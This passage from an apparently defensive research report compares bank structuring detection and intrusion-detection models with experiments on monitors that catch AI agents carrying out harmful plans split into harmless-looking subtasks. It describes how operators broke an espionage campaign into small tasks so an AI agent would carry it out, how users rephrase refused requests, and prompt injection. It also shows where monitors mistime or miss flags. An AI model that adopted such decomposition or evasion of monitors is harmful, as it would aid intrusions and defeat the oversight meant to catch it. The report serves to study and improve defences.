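The general threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, although politicians had proposed raising it. A Senate bill would set it at $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025), and a House committee sent the U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) to the full House in March. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher thresholds and may consider how long a bank has known a customer.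 However, Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) describes an order that lowers the reporting threshold for cash transactions to $1,000 for certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico.

Because of inflation, a cash deposit just under the $10,000 reporting threshold is weaker evidence of structuring than it used to be. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, so a deposit of $9,500 was once a very large sum but is now what a restaurant might take in over a good weekend. As more honest businesses handle such amounts, the likelihood ratio of a deposit this size falls, even if structurers behave as before. If the threshold had been adjusted for inflation, there would have been at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014.

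Businesses filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN. Suspicious activity reports rose to 4.8 million in 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access only about 5.4% of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

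The IRS gives a more favourable picture. In almost 89% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing. Both figures can be true because the earlier one is a share of reports, not investigations. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing, so the reports seem more useful for learning about existing suspects than for finding new ones. The same may be true of AI agents' logs, in which case keeping them searchable could be more useful than raising an alarm at every unusual pattern.

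### When a split avoids a check

Splitting a job is even weaker evidence of a harmful plan when an AI agent does it than when a bank customer splits a deposit. Agents split work because parts of a job need different tools or can run at the same time. If agents split 95% of honest jobs and all harmful ones, the likelihood ratio of splitting is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so a split barely raises the probability that a job is harmful.

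A split is better evidence when it keeps somebody from checking the work. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above $500, and an agent pays a $1,400 bill in three parts, each below the limit. A monitor could add up the parts and apply the rule to the total, as banks do with a day's deposits. If the total needs approval and none of the parts did, the monitor could look for another reason for the split, such as a supplier's request for instalments.

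Even this sign would produce false alarms. Suppose one job in a thousand is harmful, and the sign appears in one in five harmful jobs and one in a thousand honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 200. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Among a million jobs, the monitor would flag 200 harmful ones and about 1,000 honest ones. Five false alarms for each harmful job flagged might be tolerable if a flag only pauses the payment until a manager answers a question. A pause also keeps the money from being moved, which was the IRS's reason for seizing first.

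The monitor would need to know what each limit is for. If an email service accepts 100 messages an hour, an agent that sends 400 messages in four hourly batches is obeying the rule. Similarly, the shop owner whose insurance covers less than $10,000 in cash splits his deposits to comply with his policy. But when a limit is meant to trigger a review, splitting the work defeats its purpose.

Evidence that someone knew about the check would also help. Some bank employees in the IRS cases remembered customers who took back part of their cash when the amount went over $10,000, or cancelled a transaction when they learned it required a report. An agent's log could contain a similar reaction, such as a user asking for a whole job, getting a refusal and then requesting it in pieces. Honest users also rephrase requests that a filter wrongly refuses, so the monitor should compare the pieces with the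 original request before treating the change as evasion.

A deposit slip records only an amount and a date, so the IRS had to rely heavily on interviews to establish intent. An agent often writes a plan before it acts, so its log may also show why it split the work. If the reason given in the plan for making three payments is that the supplier wants instalments, the monitor can look for the supplier's message. If the reason is that a single payment would need approval, the monitor has evidence of purpose before any money moves.

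This is a good reason to think monitors can learn more from a split than banks can, but it helps more with some plans than others. An agent may omit its reason or give a false one, and a user who divides the job in private may give the agent no reason at all. A stated intention to avoid a check is therefore strong evidence, but an innocent explanation still needs to be verified, and the absence of a reason proves little.

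A monitor also has less need to prove intent when the combined job is clearly harmful. Three deposits of $9,000 add up to $27,000, which is lawful to deposit, so the bank's case depends entirely on why the customer split the money. Recombining the subtasks of a decomposed plan may reveal the harm directly, whatever the reason for the split. The reason matters more when the combined job is still ambiguous, as with the office agent's five requests.

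## Computer intrusions: joining small events into attack stages

Deposits leave no record of what connects them, so a bank has to infer it. An operating system, however, can log each time a program reads a file, starts another program or sends data over a network, so an investigator can often trace how one step led to the next. Security researchers have used such logs to detect intrusions by joining small events into stages, which is close to what a crime-script monitor would have to do. They also have their own models of how an attack unfolds, developed largely apart from criminology.

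### Seven steps in a chain

One of the earliest of these models is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). An intruder first researches the target (reconnaissance) and hides malicious code in an ordinary-looking file (weaponisation). The intruder then sends the file (delivery), gets the code to run (exploitation) and installs a program that keeps access open (installation). That program connects to a computer the intruder controls (command and control), and only then can the intruder steal or damage data (actions on objectives).

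Like a crime script, the kill chain helps defenders find places to intervene. Hutchins and colleagues made a table with a row for each step and a column for each of six kinds of defence, such as detecting or deceiving the intruder. For instance, a software patch can prevent exploitation, and an alert employee may notice the delivery. The two fields had some contact, since the paper mentions a 2009 study that applied situational crime prevention to dishonest employees, but Hutchins and colleagues took the idea of a chain from military targeting.

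They argue that blocking any one step stops the attack. This is true of a single attempt, but a persistent intruder tries again by another method, as car thieves did once immobilisers prevented hot-wiring. They reply that intruders rarely change everything at once, because they need to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down.

Their example is a series of three emails to Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009, the company's security team found a malicious attachment in an email to five people about an aerospace conference. A second email followed a day later with a new subject but the same sending address and malicious program. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated. It had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject (celebrities without make-up), and it exploited a weakness in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But it came through the same internet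 address as the second email and carried the same malicious program as both. The team used these repeated details to connect the emails and stop the third attempt.

The intruder had changed some steps and kept others, like turning only some of the cubes in Cornish's permutator. The team used shared details to connect activity almost three weeks apart, without a log linking the emails. However, Lockheed Martin chose the case to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often intruders leave no shared details, or how often such details wrongly connect unrelated people.

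### A catalogue of methods and a graph of dependencies

The American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods. It groups the methods by tactic, which is the intruder's goal, such as keeping access to a computer. Techniques are the different ways of achieving each goal. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks. A tactic is much like a scene in a crime script, and a technique is like one face of a cube in the permutator.

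The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue does not record the order in which an intruder used techniques. For example, its entry on an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 lists 26 techniques alphabetically, so creating a hidden account and sending out stolen data both appear before breaking in.

*Language*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, defines the Attack Flow format, which adds links between the actions in an attack. Each action can have effects, such as learning a password, that later actions depend on. A condition splits the flow according to whether an action succeeded, and an operator joins several paths with AND or OR.

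Suppose the office agent's five requests were steps in a password theft. An AND would join the list of names and the notice, because the sender needs both. An OR could join the web form and email, since either could collect replies. A condition would test whether anyone had replied. If nobody had, the flow could loop back to writing a new notice.

Haase, Carenzo and colleagues (2025) report in *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3* that organisations from multinationals to small startups use the format. The new version can also convert a flow into an ATT&CK table, so analysts can move between the two. The table below compares these models with a crime script.

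| Model | What it records | Order | Branches and loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | Seven steps and the defences against each | Fixed | Neither |
| ATT&CK | Intruders' goals and methods | None | Neither |
| Attack Flow | Actions, their effects and their targets | Each action links to those that depend on it | Both |
| Crime script | Scenes with their cast, props and locations | Usual order, which offenders may vary | Branches as tracks, loops if the analyst describes them |

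Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, made a similar comparison in an August 2026 article that also includes a crime script for an email payment fraud. Talos considers the kill chain too rigid for many attacks and Attack Flow graphs daunting for non-technical readers. It recommends crime scripts because they describe an attack in everyday language.

That is a good reason to use a crime script in a briefing, but it matters less for a monitor, since software can process a dense graph. A crime script's wider scope would be more useful to a monitor, since it can include recruiting helpers or laundering money as well as what happens on a computer. The best format for a monitor may therefore be a crime script written as an Attack Flow graph, with scenes as actions and explicit links between them.

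Such a graph would still leave out honest behaviour, as crime scripts do. Its figures for attacks could also be unreliable, because the Attack Flow documentation warns that analysts may have seen a behaviour too few times for precise statistics.

### How HOLMES builds stages from a log

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that automatically recognises the stages of an intrusion. Although the system is now old, it shows in unusual detail how a program can get from single events to a script. HOLMES uses its own seven stages: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, gaining higher privileges, exploring the system, moving to other computers, completing the mission and removing the traces.

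One of their examples is a test attack on a web server, the program that delivers a website's pages. The attackers took control of the server, connected it to their own computer and gained administrator rights. They then read files of usernames and scrambled passwords, sent the contents to themselves and deleted a temporary file. Most of these actions look ordinary in a log, because web servers constantly open connections and many programs read and delete files.

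HOLMES first turns the log into a graph whose nodes are programs, files, network connections, areas of memory and users. A link shows that information or control passed from one node to another, for example when a program read a file. The graph resembles a task graph, except that a task graph's nodes are pieces of work.

Next, the system compares new events with a set of rules based partly on ATT&CK. Each rule assigns a kind of event to one of the seven stages and gives it a severity. Most rules also have a causal condition. For instance, sending data to an unfamiliar address counts as completing the mission only if the graph connects the sending program to an earlier compromise and an earlier exploration step.

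This condition would still produce too many links, because information spreads widely through a computer. Suppose the captured web server writes an error message to a log file, and an administrator later opens the file in a separate program. Information has passed between the two programs, but the attacker controls only the first. To measure how weak a connection is, HOLMES calculates a path factor, the smallest number of programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole path. It is 1 for a program that the web server starts and 2 for the administrator's program. In the experiments, the rules accepted path factors up to 3, so they would have kept this link and dropped only weaker ones.

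HOLMES also learns which rule matches to ignore from four days of harmless activity. For example, a web server normally reads a password file when it starts, so HOLMES ignores that match, but ignoring every later read would hide a theft. HOLMES therefore also learns how much data normally passes between a program and a file, and stops ignoring the match if the amount rises above that level.

Finally, it scores each connected group of suspicious steps:

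score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

S is the highest severity in a stage, scored as 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no suspicious step has an S of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The weight w rises from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, so later stages count for more.

A critical compromise with nothing after it scores 10^1.1, or about 13. In one test, a user visited a malicious website, and the attack went through five of the seven stages. Its score was 10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7, or about 1.16 million. Adding the severities would have given 10 for the compromise alone and 38 for the whole attack, a much smaller difference. Milajerdi and colleagues tried several kinds of sum on training data, but the weighted product separated attacks from harmless activity best.

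A crime-script monitor could use a similar score, because it rises as the script progresses, even if some scenes are missing. But multiplying the severities makes sense only if the steps are causally linked. Otherwise, unrelated harmless events on a busy computer would eventually produce a high score.

### Detections and false alarms

Milajerdi and colleagues first tested HOLMES on nine attacks that professional testers had carried out for DARPA, the American military research agency. The logs covered about 20 days of activity on seven computers running Linux, Windows or FreeBSD, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The attacks' scores ranged from 608 to about 4.6 million, while the highest score for harmless activity was 338.

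Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the two groups perfectly. But Milajerdi and colleagues used these same results to choose the threshold, so the separation does not show how well HOLMES would handle new attacks. To test that, they ran it live for two weeks on a simulated company network, without knowing what attacks the testers had planned.

Milajerdi and colleagues noticed no missed attacks in the live test. HOLMES raised some false alarms, which came from system administrators logging in remotely from unfamiliar addresses. It treated each login as a possible compromise and added the administrator's later actions to the score. It raised no false alarms in a further two weeks of harmless activity. The researchers consider the false-positive rate acceptable but do not report the figure.

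The rules had not allowed for administrators whose harmless work resembled an attack. Their actions really were connected, so requiring stronger causal links would not have removed these false alarms. The proposed solution was to stop treating programs as untrusted when a user had started them through a server that checks identity. This would reduce false alarms about honest administrators, but an intruder who logged in with a stolen password might also escape detection.

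The live threshold was also higher, at 1,378, because the network now allowed attackers to move between computers. The attack that had scored 608 would have fallen below it. That attack was incomplete and did no harm, but every attack is incomplete at first, and a score that rises with each stage may cross the threshold only near the end of the harm window.

More recent work has found problems with the logs themselves. An attack step missing from the logs cannot appear in the graph, however good the rules are. Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, found that common logging tools were mostly built to measure performance or diagnose faults. For example, the two most widely used tools in the research they reviewed did not adequately record changes to environment variables, which are settings that programs can read and attackers often exploit.

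The FEAD system uses language models to read published reports of attacks and work out what a computer should log. It records each step of an attack as who did what to which target, and the effect on the attacked system. This is similar to Borrion and colleagues' principle that each stage of a crime script should be a transition between two situations. FEAD also gives more weight to groups of closely connected suspicious events, because attacks tend to form dense clusters in the graph during their active phases.

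FEAD's F1 score averaged 8.23% higher than those of existing systems. When the researchers tested its parts separately, better logging improved the score by 12.63% and the attention to clusters by 9.52%. A company planning to monitor AI agents should therefore check what its logs contain before refining its detector. Wang and colleagues also say false alarms remain a problem for this kind of detection, since routine updates and maintenance can look like attacks.

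### An espionage campaign that used AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which an AI agent did most of the technical work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its report that November. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

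The report divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little | Selected the organisations and started the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Very little |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for a way in, tested it and reported | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved their use and access to sensitive systems |
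| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the results by value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | Apparently passed access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, they spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The agents sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check their results.

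The agents attacked several targets in parallel, and after breaking in they explored again from inside the network, so the campaign did not follow a single line through the kill chain. Attack Flow could represent both the parallel attacks and the return to exploration. The kill chain ends when the intruder acts on the original objective, so it does not cover the campaign's last phase. A crime script would normally include such an aftermath.

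The human approvals are possible pinch points. At each one, the agents had finished a stage, summarised what they had found and were waiting for permission to do something more harmful. If those exchanges appeared in the logs, a monitor could review the work before the next stage began. But honest security testers may use similar approvals. Companies hire them to break into their systems, often with the same tools, and the main difference is whether the owner has agreed. A monitor could ask for evidence of that agreement at the approval point.

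The operators' software presented the work to Claude as small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reported in August 2026 that criminals were splitting up their work with AI tools in the same way.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attack involved thousands of requests and several operations per second, faster than any human could work. Anthropic does not describe the detector or say whether it had connected the tasks into a script. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. This was probably too late to prevent harm from at least some of the successful intrusions.

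Sustained activity was a useful sign in this case, but a slower campaign might not have produced it. Many legitimate automated jobs also run quickly and for a long time. A monitor that recognised the stages would have a better chance of catching a slow intruder, provided it could connect the tasks.

### What the list of techniques missed

Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the group with other malicious users in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

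GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had an agent link the techniques into a complete operation and decide what to do next. The version of ATT&CK they used had no entry for this. MITRE's October 2026 version added entries for AI-related techniques and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

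The finding supports recording links as well as actions, but less strongly than it first appears. Anthropic designed the risk score, and part of it measures how much the model contributed to the harm, so an operation in which an agent did most of the work was likely to score highly. The comparison of technique counts is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the score's exact formula. Thirty techniques can belong to one organised operation or to many unfinished experiments, and it is impossible to tell which from a list of the techniques alone.

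Common techniques, such as sending deceptive emails to particular people, appeared about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, so their likelihood ratio for telling the two groups apart was about 1. Others, including extracting stored passwords and controlling other computers remotely, were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group as in the whole set. But all 832 accounts were malicious, so Anthropic would need the same figures for honest security testers to find out whether these techniques distinguish intruders from them.

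### Doubts about the report

Outside researchers criticised how little of Anthropic's account they could check. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected to the lack of indicators of compromise (traces such as internet addresses or malicious files that other defenders can search for). He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these indicators, other organisations cannot tell whether the same group attacked them too.

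Others questioned how independently the agents had worked. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group. Tentler doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could.

The objection about indicators is more serious. The estimate of 80% to 90% comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own records, and MITRE's entry appears to rely on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm the estimate. With indicators, other defenders could have looked for the same intruder, as Lockheed Martin's team did in 2009. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is less damaging because Anthropic says the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Neither objection gives much reason to doubt that the work was divided into small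 tasks, which is the part of the case that matters most for a crime-script monitor.

### Links in a log and links between sessions

HOLMES can rely on its links because the operating system can record what programs do. A program normally needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. If a program read a stolen file and then sent data to an outside address, the log contains both events and identifies the program. HOLMES therefore rarely has to infer that a connection exists, though it still has to assess whether the connection matters. It assumes that the intruder has not tampered with the operating system or its logs.

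An AI agent's log contains some links of this kind. If one tool call saves a list of names and the next opens the same file, the connection is as clear as in HOLMES. But a language model also receives the earlier conversation as input at each step, and any part of it may influence what the model does. Linking each subtask to everything before it would recreate the problem of the administrator reading the error log, on a much larger scale. The monitor would have to determine which earlier information the agent used.

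Separate sessions create the opposite problem, because the log may contain no link between them. A user can copy a result from one session and paste it into another a week later. In the espionage campaign, software outside the model tracked the attack and combined results from several sessions. Each session's log could contain its inputs and outputs, but not the transfer of results between sessions. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in HOLMES, which may not fully connect the parts of an attack if the intruder enters at several points and no information passes between those points.

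The monitor would then have to infer links from shared content, as Lockheed Martin's team did with the three emails. Two sessions that contain the same forty addresses of a firm's accounts staff are probably related, but the fact that two sessions mention the same popular email service is almost no evidence that they are.

Even rare coincidences add up when a monitor compares many sessions. A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs. If unrelated sessions matched by chance only once in a billion pairs, the monitor would still create about 500 false links. It could make fewer false links by comparing only sessions from the same account, but it would then miss a plan spread over several accounts.

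A company could restore some of the missing links by labelling the files its agents produce and checking for those labels when a user uploads a file. This would work if the user moved the file unchanged, but not if they retyped the important parts or took them to another company's agent.

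## Experiments with monitors that read a whole sequence of subtasks

A monitor that sees all the subtasks of a plan in one log still has to work out what they would accomplish together. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether monitors can do this by running them on harmful and harmless sequences of subtasks and counting how many of each the monitors flag.

### Judging each request together with the earlier ones

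For *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2025) built DecomposedHarm, a dataset that later researchers have reused. They took harmful jobs from an older test of AI agents, divided each into requests that seem harmless separately, and had people check the divisions. The section on agents has 582 harmful sequences, each with 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful sequence is marked at the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, usually the last one.

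Their monitor is a language model that rereads the user's requests each time a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that the requests so far serve a harmful aim, and halts the work once the estimate crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, the main result was that, among ten models, a small one with a carefully written prompt did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing random harmless requests into the harmful ones made the plans harder to recognise.

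The scoring did not penalize monitors for flagging harmful users too early. Any flag at or before the marked request counted as a success, even one on the first request. The dataset contained only the users' messages, so nobody could check whether the agent had done anything harmful by the time of the flag.

Pramod and colleagues reran nine versions of the monitor's prompt on newer models, after adding the agent's side of the conversations. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, the plainest prompt flagged 94% of the harmful runs while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The four versions with worked examples could not stay within that 10% limit, because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless runs. With another open model, Qwen3.6 27B, two of those four met the limit. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore need retuning for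 another.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message greatly increases the amount of text a monitor must read. Suppose a run has 30 messages, about the average in these experiments, and each is 100 words long. A monitor that reads each message once reads 3,000 words, while one that rereads the conversation after every message reads 100 + 200 + … + 3,000 = 46,500 words, or 15.5 times as much. Asking the monitor to reason step by step multiplied the text it wrote by 49 to 80 on Gemma and by 38 to 113 on Qwen3.6. This reasoning separated harmful from harmless runs slightly better on Gemma and slightly worse on Qwen3.6, so it did not justify the extra computation.

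Using a smaller model saves more. A Qwen3.5 monitor with 2 billion parameters that read the whole conversation flagged 88% of harmful runs within the 10% limit, compared with 97% for the version with 27 billion.

Pramod and colleagues also repeated the test with harmless requests mixed in. With a probability of one half, they inserted one into each gap between harmful requests, and recall on Gemma fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. This result covers only light mixing, since a patient user could add far more harmless work.

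### Adding what the agent did

Pramod and colleagues completed the conversations by having Gemma write the agent's reply to each request, including its tool calls and invented results from 25 tools. Of the full benchmark's 6,219 transcripts, 1,165 come from the original sequences, 582 are harmful ones with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 show the agent refusing to continue. The other 2,828 concern prompt injection, an attack in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output, such as an email it reads.

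They tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for general language models, and three used guard models, which developers train specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Four of the prompts show best what a monitor gains from reading the whole sequence:

- The message-by-message monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates how harmful the action in it is.
- The sequential monitor reads the conversation so far and rates the intention behind all the tasks together. It gives a rating after every message, including the user's.
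- The action-judging monitor reads the same conversation but rates only the agent's latest action.
- Extract-and-evaluate uses two steps. The first picks out at least five revealing quotations from the conversation. The second sees only those quotations and the user's first message, and gives the rating.

### Scoring when the flag comes

The harm window gives these monitors credit only for a first flag at a useful time. Pramod and colleagues define it with three points in a run. E is the message in which the agent first commits to anything harmful, O is the message in which it commits to the overall goal, and O_exec is the tool call that achieves the goal. The window is then

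W = [E, O_exec], with E ≤ O ≤ O_exec.

If t* is the message with the first flag, the aim is to choose a monitor and a threshold that

maximise P(t* is in W, given a harmful run), while P(any flag, given a harmless run) ≤ 0.10.

In the phishing run from the opening section, E is message 25, O is message 67 and O_exec is message 68. The window is therefore 44 messages long, compared with a median of 10 for decomposed plans. A flag at message 14, where the agent only drafts the email, is too early to receive credit.

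The window is stricter at its start than at its end. In the same run, the emails go out at message 32, the agent has saved the stolen passwords by message 44, and it uses them to log in at message 51. A flag at message 60 would still earn full credit, although several people had already lost their passwords. The window measures whether a monitor flags the run before the agent reaches its final goal, and people are often harmed before then.

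### High recall, poor timing

The table shows the results for decomposed plans with Gemma as the monitor. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other two columns show the best results each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
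|---|---|---|---|
| Message-by-message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| Sequential | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
| Action-judging | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |

Reading the whole conversation helps recall. The sequential monitor flagged about 96% of the harmful runs, while the message-by-message monitor flagged 78%. But the sequential monitor placed its first flag inside the window in 17% of harmful runs, the lowest share of the four monitors. Having it judge the agent's latest action lowered recall by about one percentage point and more than doubled that share. The action-judging monitor had better timing than the sequential one on all ten models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors.

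Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each figure separately, and only the message-by-message monitor reaches both of its figures with the same threshold. A stricter threshold can improve the timing by suppressing early flags, even though it also misses some harmful runs. The team also chose the thresholds using the harmless runs on which they measured false positives, whereas a company has to set its threshold before it sees the traffic. They therefore ran a second test, setting each threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the harmless runs. The next table shows where in the run the first flags came in that test, as shares of the harmful runs.

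| Monitor | Early | In the window | Late | Never | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-by-message | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Sequential | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Action-judging | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 8% |

These figures are more realistic, and they change the ranking. The message-by-message monitor now has better timing than the action-judging one, probably because it doesn't see the earlier messages. Without them, a preparatory step looks less suspicious, so the monitor more often flags a run only when the action itself looks harmful. The drawback is that it misses more than a fifth of the harmful runs. Hardly any monitor flags late, so how good their timing is depends on how one judges early flags.

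### What the early flags were reacting to

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message, searching for a target's login details or profiling a private person from public pages. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late and the monitor was right. Only one flag, raised when the agent read its own user's mailbox, had no harmful content before it.

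Some of the sequential monitor's flags counted as early because of how they were scored. That monitor also rates the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. The window starts with the agent's reply, so a flag on that request received no credit. When Pramod and colleagues ignored ratings of all messages except the agent's, the sequential monitor's best in-window share rose from 17% to 41%, just below the action-judging monitor's 43%.

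They also tried opening the window earlier. Four extra messages raised the best in-window share to 63% for extract-and-evaluate and 58% for the action-judging monitor, and sixteen raised it to 86% and 83%. Many early flags were therefore not wild guesses from the start of the run, though sixteen messages is a large allowance, about half of an average run.

### Is an early flag a mistake?

The monitor is arguably wrong, because drafting a notice to staff harms nobody and an honest contractor may draft the same notice. Stopping the work at that point means acting on a guess, even if the guess turns out to be right. The reviewer also has a weak case, because the log does not yet show what the user meant to do with the draft. The user can explain the draft away, or start again elsewhere with a better idea of what the monitor flags.

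But a crime script is also supposed to provide early warning, since it covers the ordinary scenes before the crime. If a monitor recognises a password theft from its preparation, waiting for the first harmful commitment only gives the thief more time. Yet a flag raised during preparation would count as a failure under the window.

The false-positive limit strengthens this second argument. Each of the four monitors could flag at most about one in ten harmless runs. If a monitor flags the drafting step in most harmful runs and stays within that limit, it must be responding to something that most harmless runs lack. The argument is weaker, though, if the harmless runs don't closely resemble the harmful ones. They are ordinary multi-step jobs, and some open with almost the same request as their harmful partner, but Pramod and colleagues do not report how closely the later steps match. If few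 harmless runs include real IT staff writing real security notices, we can infer little from the limit about how often the monitors would wrongly flag such staff.

*DreamGuard* (2026) instead measures whether a monitor intervenes before the first hazardous action, and reports that its own system did so in 96.3% of cases on one benchmark. If sending the email is the first hazardous action in the phishing run, a flag at message 14 would count as a success by that measure but a failure by the harm window.

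*StepSafe* (2026) labels three points instead of choosing one as the right time for a monitor to act: the first action that reveals specific preparation for the harm, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the first that causes irreversible harm. In the phishing run these would probably be the draft at message 14, the commitment at message 25 and the sending of the emails at message 32. Researchers can then report how often a monitor gives early warning, how often it acts at the first unsafe action and how often it acts too late.

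This seems the better way to test a crime-script monitor, because the right response differs at each point. At the first signal, the monitor could watch the run more closely or ask who hired the sender. At the boundary, it could pause the run. If an early flag leads to a question, an honest contractor loses a minute, but if it closes the account, the contractor could lose the job. The harm window counts every flag as a block, which makes early flags look worse than they need to be.

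### Flags on requests that the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues used the transcripts that end in a refusal to test whether a monitor reacts to harmful acts or to harmful talk. They took 548 harmful runs and made three copies of each. In one copy, the agent refuses instead of making its first harmful commitment. Nothing harmful has happened by then, so they count any flag on that copy as a false positive.

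On most models, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, although they stayed within the 10% limit on ordinary harmless work. On Gemma, the message-by-message monitor flagged 28%, the extract-and-evaluate monitor 38%, and the action-judging monitor 47%.

This is largely the problem of early flags again. Each copy is identical to the original run until the refusal, and nearly all of these flags fell on the shared part. A monitor that flags an agent for drafting a phishing email will do so whether or not the agent later refuses to send it. When the refusal came later in the run, the action-judging monitor flagged up to 83% of the copies on Gemma, but the additional flags were justified because they came after the agent had begun to do harm.

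Another problem with the sequential monitor is that it flagged 82% to 99% of the copies on the nine models that could meet the 10% limit. On most models, it gave the refusal an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. The monitor is asked what the tasks are for, so it treats a refusal that says they look like fraud as confirmation that they are.

These flags are errors if the monitor's only purpose is to stop harmful actions, because the agent has already stopped and the flag wastes a reviewer's time. But if the company also wants to know who keeps trying, a refused request is good evidence about the user, who may rephrase it or take it to another agent. The company could record refusals for this purpose without interrupting anyone. Either way, it should include refused requests when it sets the threshold, because real traffic will contain them and the 10% limit did not allow for them.

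The sequential monitor shows the same weakness more clearly on prompt injection. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The sequential monitor's AUC on Gemma was 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the action-judging monitor's was 0.985. A crime-script monitor should therefore match scenes to the agent's actions and treat people's requests as context.

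### How far the results carry

The benchmark probably makes detection easier than it would be in practice. The message-by-message monitor caught 78% of the harmful runs without seeing any earlier step, which would be impossible if every step looked harmless. In the phishing run, the user eventually asks the agent to log in with other people's passwords and send the findings to an address that contains the word "hacker". One of the 25 tools was for creating a virus. Much of the benchmark therefore tests plans with some suspicious steps, and it is less useful for evaluating monitors on the harder case, in which the steps are suspicious only when considered together.

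One model, Gemma, wrote all the agent's replies and made up the tools' results in the decomposed plans. It was also given the harmful goal, and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. This could have left clues that real runs lack. To test this, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite 50 runs without being told the goal. The sequential monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that giving Gemma the goal did little to inflate the monitor's score, but the runs could still contain other clues that real runs lack.

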